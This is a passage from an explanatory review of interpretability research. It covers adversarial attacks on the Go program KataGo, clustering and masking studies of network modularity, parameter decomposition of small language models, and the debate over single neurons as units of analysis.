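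lightvector, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion of the attack, gives a plausible reason. After the extra training, KataGo understood rings much better when the capture was close, but an attacker could still win by making the group impossible to save many moves earlier. The network needs several rounds of training for this understanding to spread back from the capture to the moves that made it inevitable.

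Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits it won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work. The team also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. After Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

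For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo usually beat the adversaries it had already met, but new adversaries still won with variations of the ring. These variations differed in ways that hardly matter to human players, such as the shape of the stones inside the ring. KataGo seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning to judge rings in general. The third defence was the vision transformer.

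| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's or the transformer's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
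| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The higher win rate against the May 2024 network, for example, doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat. The defences did make some attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% with more search suggests. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks was the bottleneck. In the repeated contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

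By 2026 KataGo supported transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Greater strength alone is little reason to expect the weakness to disappear, since the original KataGo was already superhuman and the 2024 transformer also lost to ring attacks. But the win rates in the table come from networks no newer than May 2024, so they don't show how easy current networks are to beat.

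### Why planning extends further than judging groups

How well a local rule fits each problem seems to explain the difference. Convolution can't, since both the Sokoban network and the original KataGo use it. In Sokoban, whether a box can move to the next square depends mainly on the squares around it, on both a 10 × 10 grid and a 40 × 40 one. A longer route needs more repetitions of the same step. The network fails when the signal becomes too weak to support them, which is why multiplying some weights by 1.2 helps.

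Whether a Go group is safe depends on the whole group. If Wu's suggestion is correct, KataGo's local rule works on almost every shape that arises in self-play, but it depends on an assumption that is false for groups that form a ring. Repeating the rule wouldn't help, because the information would go round the ring again, and strengthening the signal could make KataGo more confident in the wrong answer. The network would need a different way to evaluate ring-shaped groups.

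This comparison is less certain for Go, because nobody in these studies has identified KataGo's rule for judging groups. Researchers worked out the Sokoban procedure from the network's weights and confirmed important steps by changing them.

The tests were also very different. The Go researchers trained a program to search for positions that KataGo misjudges, while the Sokoban researchers used existing levels and a few simple designs of their own. A program that searched for difficult Sokoban levels would probably find many failures on ordinary 10 × 10 grids too, because the network already fails on some of them and small, irrelevant changes can alter its plan.

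## Splitting a network into parts by its weights

Researchers found the plan in the Sokoban network and the word-matching heads in BERT by choosing a behaviour and looking for the components that produce it. Others have started from the weights and tried to divide the network more systematically. They have grouped neurons by the strength of their connections, searched for the smallest set of weights that can do a given subtask, and rewritten the weights as a sum of simple pieces. If any of these methods produced cleanly separated parts, a researcher could study each part alone and work out how it would respond to an unfamiliar input.

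### Clusters of strongly connected neurons

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) proposes a measure of how well a network separates into clusters, which Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) extended to larger networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. The method treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight connecting them, whether positive or negative. A program then looks for clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. The score for a division into clusters X₁ to X_k is the normalized cut:

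n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the link strengths of every neuron in the cluster, so it counts a link inside the cluster twice, once for each end. A lower score means the clusters are more separate from each other.

Suppose a network has two input neurons, A1 and A2, two middle neurons, B1 and B2, and two outputs, C1 and C2. The links A1–B1, B1–C1, A2–B2 and B2–C2 have strength 5, and the four links that cross over (A1–B2, A2–B1, B1–C2 and B2–C1) have strength 1. If the clusters are A1, B1, C1 and A2, B2, C2, links with a total strength of 4 leave each cluster. Each cluster's volume is 6 + 12 + 6 = 24, so

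n-cut = 4/24 + 4/24 ≈ 0.33.

Swapping B1 and B2 between the clusters would cut the four strong links instead and raise the score to 20/24 + 20/24 ≈ 1.67. If all eight links had strength 3, the original division would score 1.

Any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, so the researchers compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The six-neuron network is too small for this comparison to be useful, because one in six shuffled copies can be divided just as well as the original.

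The 2020 experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small images. After the main training, the researchers kept training each network while gradually removing 90% of its weights, then divided it into four clusters. They trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training.

| Images | Dropout | Networks more clusterable than all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
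|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The differences are consistent but small. With four clusters, a score of 2 means that on average half of a cluster's volume comes from links that leave it. In the most clusterable group of networks, that share averaged 43%, compared with 50% for the shuffled networks. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

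Networks can also form clusters without learning a general method. The researchers trained ten networks without dropout on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. All ten learned the labels, and each was more clusterable than every one of its shuffles. They had the same average score as the networks trained on images of clothing.

Filan and colleagues also tested six well-known image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each was more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies of itself. Medium-sized convolutional networks usually weren't more clusterable than their shuffled copies, unless the researchers used dropout and removed weights.

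In another experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were the same and the answer was that digit. In the other, they were random and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately, then combine the results. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their scores weren't lower in absolute terms.

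### Do the clusters have distinct functions?

Even very sparse connections between two groups of neurons don't guarantee separate functions, as Béna and Goodman showed with their two-module network. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested what the clusters do. They split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

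They first removed each group and measured the loss of accuracy. Unusually important groups were more common than chance would predict, but results for the typical group varied. Among the ImageNet classifiers, for example, it was more important than a random group in VGG-16 but slightly less important in ResNet-18.

In every network tested this way, removing a group affected the different classes more evenly, on average, than removing random neurons did. If a group were a module for recognizing dogs, say, removing it should have mainly harmed the classification of dogs.

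The clusters did better on a test of what their neurons respond to. For each group of neurons tested, the researchers generated an image to activate it as strongly as possible. In the large VGG networks, such an image typically activated a cluster about 10–20% more strongly than a random group, so the neurons in a cluster tend to respond to related features. Many classes can share a feature such as fur or a curved edge, which would explain why the clusters aren't specific to classes. Clustering neurons by how similarly they respond to images, instead of by weights, gave broadly similar results.

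This mismatch may be common. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons of small networks by what makes them active and, separately, by how they affect the output. The two groupings had little in common. "Neurons that do the same job" can therefore mean two different things, and a network may be modular in one sense but not the other.

### Masks that isolate the weights for a subtask

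Two functions can also share neurons without sharing weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compares neurons to wires that can carry many signals and treats the weights as doing the computation, so it looks for modules among individual weights. Like the later search for BERT's subnetworks, its method freezes a trained network and trains only a mask. Unlike that search, it masks single weights instead of whole heads and layers, and it trains the mask on examples from one subtask. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of staying in the network. Training adjusts these probabilities to reduce the error, with a penalty for keeping weights, and the final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

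For weight i, the adjustable number is lᵢ, the probability of keeping it is 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)), and training minimizes

error on the subtask + α Σᵢ lᵢ.

A larger α removes more weights. The researchers can also invert the mask, removing only the weights it selected, to see what the rest of the network can still do.

They used this method to test for two properties that a modular network should have: specialization (using different weights for different functions) and reuse (using the same weights whenever the same function is needed).

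One test of specialization used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the middle layers than in the first and last, so the networks specialized to some extent. An ordinary feedforward network left with only its weights for addition tended to add even when the input indicated multiplication.

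The test for reuse gave the opposite result. The networks received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. They learned addition twice, although one adder could compute both sums. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on c + d at 100%. Removing the weights for c + d reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on a + b at 99%. The result was the same even when the network received one pair at a time and could have used the same weights for both.

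This is an unusually clean double dissociation, but the two modules have the same function. A neurologist who saw it in patients might conclude that the two parts had different functions.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the weights must both move data and transform it. To share an adder, the network would have to convert both pairs of numbers to the same internal format and then send each result to the right output. Sharing seemed to depend more on whether two tasks used the same input and output neurons than on whether they required the same operation.

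Reuse matters for unfamiliar inputs because a shared part is trained on more varied inputs. Suppose a network learns to compute a × b and (c + d) × e, where every number is below 10. A shared multiplier would be trained on first factors up to 18, because c + d can be that large. It might then handle 15 × 7, even though a was never above 9 in training. A separate multiplier for a × b would not have been trained on first factors that large.

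### Why networks fail on new commands

Csordás and colleagues applied the same method to SCAN, a dataset that pairs simple commands with the actions they describe, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. In one version of the dataset, the training set contains "jump" only by itself but includes other verbs in many combinations, such as "walk twice". The test set contains combinations with "jump". Earlier researchers had found that standard networks generalize poorly to these.

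There are two possible explanations. A network may have learned a general rule for "twice" but not that "jump" is a verb like "walk", so it can't apply the rule to "jump". Or it may have learned only separate patterns for the combinations it has seen.

To distinguish between them, the researchers first trained networks on all kinds of commands, including combinations with "jump", so the networks could learn that "jump" behaves like other verbs. They then trained a mask using only the restricted training set. If the weights that handle "walk twice" also handle "jump twice", the mask should keep the weights needed for both. Instead, the masked networks did much worse on the combinations with "jump". In the output layer of the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the weights that produce the action JUMP.

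According to Csordás and colleagues, these networks use separate weights for combinations that follow the same rule. This would explain why a network fails on "jump twice" when its training data doesn't include it. The network would have to learn the weights for that combination from examples of it, even if it had already learned "walk twice". The network is then more like a lookup table than like the two heuristics that could add 47 and 38 without having seen that pair.

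However, the penalty pushes the mask towards the smallest set of weights that can handle the restricted commands, which may not be the set the full network normally uses. The network could have both a general mechanism for "twice" and patterns for "walk twice" that need fewer weights, and the mask might keep only those patterns. The double-addition experiment is more convincing because removing the selected weights from the full network left it unable to do the sum.

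The researchers found the same kind of gap on school-style mathematics problems, where masks trained on easy problems left out weights needed for harder ones of the same type. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered mainly for one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label pictures of aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have blue backgrounds. Two classes can use the same neurons through different weights, so this is compatible with the finding that clusters of neurons aren't specific to classes.

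### Writing the weights as a sum of simple components

A mask has to keep or remove each weight as a whole, but one weight can contribute to several computations. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original values.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y. Its weight matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and it is the sum of two simpler matrices:

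- One component reads x + y and adds twice that amount to both outputs.
- The other reads x − y, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

If x and y are equal in every example, removing the second component changes nothing. One could also split the matrix into its four separate weights, but then almost every example would need all four. The aim of parameter decomposition is to find components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input.

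In general, it approximates a weight matrix W as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where the vector v_c is the direction that component c reads from its input and u_c is the direction that it writes to its output. A matrix of the form u_c v_cᵀ is said to have rank one. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations on features in superposition.

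The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it needed a lot of memory. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. The method estimated each component's importance from gradients, which can be misleading.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They used rank-one components and trained small helper networks to predict how much each component matters on a given input. The prediction, g_c, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number m_c between g_c and 1:

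W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ.

The network with weights W′ must give nearly the same output as the original, and a penalty pushes every g_c towards 0. Any amount of a component may be missing if its g_c is 0, but the component always stays if its g_c is 1. This method recovered the mechanisms of small artificial networks in which the researchers already knew them.

The random amounts make the test stricter. If the method always removed every unneeded component completely, a decomposition could pass the test with a separate component for each training example, which reproduces the right output when all the others are off. This would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. With random amounts, many of these components would be partly on at the same time and spoil the output. The test also detects two components that cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing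 either one alone does.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Their toy transformer had to find an earlier copy of a marker and output the token after it. The method recovered the expected two steps, in which one attention layer links each token to the one before it and the next uses that link to find the answer. They also decomposed GPT-2 small, but only on two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods.

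### The parts of a small language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a whole language model, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The decomposition has to withstand random removal and also an adversary, a search program that looks for the combination of partial removals that most disrupts the output.

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available components, and about 205 of the 9,972 were needed at a typical position in a text.

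Many components have easily described roles. In the second layer, one is active on the word "it", another on forms of "to be", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Easy descriptions alone are weak evidence, though. Shi and colleagues cite a different kind of decomposition that scored nearly as well on several common measures even when its directions had barely moved from random starting values.

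The number of components in use gives better evidence that they reflect the network's own structure. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count, when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. The comparison methods used more parts whenever more were available, splitting broad features into narrower ones.

The other finding is that attention to recent tokens came largely from one pair of components that spanned several heads. Researchers often attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", and this model has a head that fits the description. But removing the pair's contribution stopped all the heads that had attended to recent tokens from doing so. The natural parts of a network may therefore differ from the units in its design, such as heads, which researchers usually remove one at a time.

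Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a few predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One path carries information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and another responds to the verb by making pronouns more likely. Removing one component from the first path changes the top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", but the corresponding components aren't specifically male. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

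In another example, the model predicts ">" after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing two components reduces this to 0.046 and makes other closing symbols, such as ")", more likely. The model therefore still predicts a closing symbol but is less able to identify the correct one.

These components look more like narrow rules than steps in a general procedure, but the study doesn't settle which description is better. The researchers measured how strongly components influence each other on particular texts, which they point out isn't the same as working out the computation. Listing simple parts doesn't settle the question either, as the full adders in the first section showed.

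### How a small circuit can mislead

The princess example also illustrates a general problem with circuits. They can look like the whole mechanism when they are only part of it. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest components that would produce "her", without using the adversary, they found six. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, and they also worked for "The lady lost".

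But when the adversary could partly restore the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components. Many of these apparently suppress other predictions, which is unnecessary when the components that produce those predictions are switched off. Even the larger set isn't complete, since the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

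Bushnaq and colleagues argue that most studies that use masks to find subnetworks probably have this problem. If they are right, the masks for SCAN and the subnetworks of BERT show what part of a network can do by itself, which may differ from what it does inside the full network. This matters for unfamiliar inputs because they may activate the components that a small circuit leaves out.

### How far the decomposition holds

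The 2026 decomposition only partly passes its own test, in which an adversary can tamper only with components deemed partly or wholly unneeded. The researchers measured how much this changed the model's predictions using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Longer searches found much more damaging combinations.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
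|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some failures of this kind may be harmless, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many inactive components in a way that would almost never happen by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't think a decomposition must withstand every attack, but they can't yet say how much resistance is enough.

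The components also don't capture all of the model's ability. When the researchers kept only the components needed at each position, the model predicted text about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training. Language models improve fastest early in training, so the drop in ability is smaller than that fraction suggests, but the result is still far from the finished model's performance.

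The method is also hard to scale. The model is tiny by current standards, and the helper network that predicts which components are needed has about eight times as many weights as the model itself. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduced the computing resources needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. This made it possible to study a 12-layer model, though one still only about the size of GPT-2 small.

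Their work also gives some evidence that components found on one kind of text may not be valid on another. They first fitted components using only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The components reproduced the model's output on those lines, but removing them disrupted its predictions on other text. The two lines use only some of the directions in the model's internal state, so the fitting did not constrain what the components do in the other directions.

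The researchers solved this by also training on general text, with one large leftover component per matrix to handle everything that the two lines don't need. They could then remove the "np" and "pd" completions with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The method doesn't train for swaps, so this result is good evidence that the components work as described.

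In a larger test, they extracted the 1,638 components that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages. A model with only these components behaved similarly to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the reduced model often repeated a single word, such as "the" in English.

One component was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. If the network uses a separate component for indentation in Python, that would fit the lack of reuse that Csordás and colleagues found. But indentation has a different role in each language, so these may be different jobs.

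These experiments mostly compare kinds of text that are common in the Pile, so they don't test inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. A decomposition could fail on such inputs even if it worked perfectly on the Pile. The helper network is trained only on the Pile, so its predictions of which components are needed may be wrong on other inputs. Weights that matter only on other inputs could end up in the leftover part, since removing them wouldn't affect the output on any text used for fitting.

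One advantage of parameter decomposition is that the components and the leftover part always add up to the original weights, so together they reproduce the model exactly on any input. Researchers could therefore give the model unfamiliar text, remove the supposedly unneeded components, and see whether its predictions change.

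## Separate neurons for separate kinds of task in language models

Grouping neurons by the strength of their connections didn't reliably produce parts with distinct jobs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) instead identified the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks and checked which tasks share them. Tasks of a similar kind shared far more of these neurons than tasks of different kinds, although even similar tasks had less than a quarter of their most important neurons in common.

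### Four kinds of task

The researchers chose four domains that rely on largely separate networks in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after "The actresses".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what short programs output.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a hollow rubber duck floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how Ali feels after winning a competition.

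Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The six models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each model has more than a million MLP neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron at once:

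score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much a slight rise in the neuron's activation increases the right answer's lead over the altered prompt's answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores highly only if its activation both differs between the two prompts and influences the answer.

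For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

They then tested whether the neurons affect the answers. While a model did one task, they replaced the activations of the neurons listed for another task with those from the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

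| Domain of the listed neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

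These results are a set of double dissociations, clearest for language. For social reasoning, the difference in lost accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs of tasks. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19 points.

In one example, the researchers asked a model how being left in a hot car would affect a rubber band. When they switched off language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they switched off physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

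### How separate the domains are

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks with 2,000 listed neurons each share about 460 of them. Two tasks from different domains share about 120, whereas two random lists of the same length from a model with 2 million neurons would share about two. So the tasks in a domain don't all use one fixed set of neurons, and tasks in different domains use some of the same neurons.

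The separation also depends on how long the lists of neurons are. The table shows the overlap averaged over the six models, and the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B, the only model in which the researchers varied how many neurons they replaced.

| Neurons listed per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within a domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
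| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but that doesn't explain why damage to other domains grows so much faster than damage within a domain. Specialization seems to be concentrated in the most important neurons, while many of the less important ones serve several domains.

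The size of the loss also depends on the type of ablation. Activations from an altered prompt push the model towards a wrong answer, which does more harm than just removing information. When the researchers used average activations instead, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points in Qwen2.5-32B, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Both were still larger than the losses in other domains. But removing the neurons listed for one physical task evidently does little harm to the other physical tasks, so the neurons for physical reasoning only weakly fit the idea of a module.

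Han and colleagues also checked whether their prompts or method could have created the pattern by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small. The model got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains. The analysis found separate neurons for language, but hardly any separation between the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to do the tasks. The comparison shows that the prompts and method don't automatically produce four domains. But GPT-2 small is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and it usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, which leaves the method little to detect.

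Another possibility is that tasks in the same domain share neurons because they use similar words. To test this, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by their shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best grouping by prompt similarity, which compared the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, but this extra overlap was only about a third as large when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning as when they controlled for words alone.

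These checks compare the prompts but not the answers. The lists are based on activity just before the model answers, when many neurons may help produce a particular kind of word, such as a number or an emotion. Some of the overlap may therefore come from similar answers rather than shared reasoning. The lists also don't show what the neurons compute, and the arithmetic lists may well include heuristic neurons like those Nikankin and colleagues found.

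Han and colleagues suggest that models separate these domains because computations that share neurons would interfere with each other. Specialization in the brain might instead save energy, but that reason wouldn't apply to models, because training doesn't penalize them for having more active neurons. The interference explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

### Modules that don't line up with neurons

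A network can also have separate functions that no division of its neurons would reveal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. Suppose that a network with two neurons uses a quantity x for one task and y for another:

1. **Single neurons.** One neuron outputs x and the other outputs y, so removing either neuron affects only one task.
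2. **Rotated subspaces.** The neurons output x + y and x − y. Removing either one harms both tasks, but x and y lie along two directions at right angles, so a rotation of the coordinates separates them.
3. **General linear subspaces.** The neurons output x + y and y. The directions for x and y are now 45° apart. A rotation can't change that angle, but a transformation that also stretches or slants the coordinates can separate them.

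A subspace is a set of directions, such as a line or a plane within a larger space. In general, Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that transforms the network's activations h into three blocks:

Qh = (part for task A, part for task B, everything else).

At the first level, Q can only reorder the neurons. At the second, it can rotate the coordinates, and at the third, it can be any reversible linear transformation, with a limit on how much it distorts the space. To test the result, the researchers set one block to zero, transform back and let the network continue. They then calculate a dissociation index:

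smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two side effects,

or zero if this is negative. If removing A's part costs task A 60 points and task B 10, and removing B's part costs task B 50 points and task A 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The researchers trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks and tried to separate two of them. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the function that replaces a neuron's total input with zero when it is negative. Others used tanh, which squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

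| Division of the network | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the single-neuron row, the researchers assigned neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. Searching for a better assignment in the tanh networks raised the index only to 0.08. Someone who removed neurons from these networks would conclude that the two tasks weren't separate, although separate subspaces support them. Every rotation is a linear transformation, so the last row should never be lower than the one above it. It is lower for the softplus networks, which shows that the search for subspaces is imperfect.

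A flexible enough transformation might create a dissociation that isn't there. To check this, Saha and colleagues used ten other networks, which received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other. Linear subspaces gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random transformations with the same amount of distortion and 0.01 for transformations fitted to shuffled answers. They also found almost no separation between tasks that use the same computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay.

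These networks also show why linear probes can mislead. The researchers could read the motion evidence fairly accurately from a single direction, but removing that direction changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, Saha and colleagues found one subspace where sentences with the same grammatical structure were close together, and another where sentences with the same meaning were close together. Dividing up the original coordinates separated structure from meaning much less well. But they didn't remove either subspace to see which abilities the model lost, so the result shows that the two kinds of information can be separated but doesn't show that separate parts of the model use them.

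This is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, because they studied neurons inside the MLP layers, whereas Saha and colleagues studied the output of a whole layer, which in these models is the residual stream. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, single neurons could be useful units in the MLP layers even though single coordinates of the residual stream are not.

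### Are single neurons natural units?

For several years, many researchers thought that language models did not have separate neurons for separate kinds of task. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as features meant to be easier to interpret.

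In 2026, several groups argued for a return to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case for neurons in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood.

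In this account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one job and then took on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. The linguist Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

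*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence in November. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons were enough to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some mix unrelated roles.

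The model could still use many neurons at a time despite the first of these results. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction may involve a very large number of them.

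*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both prompts.

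Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that a neuron's contribution in a given context is usually easy to interpret. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has one function overall, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these are mostly related to that fact.

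*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

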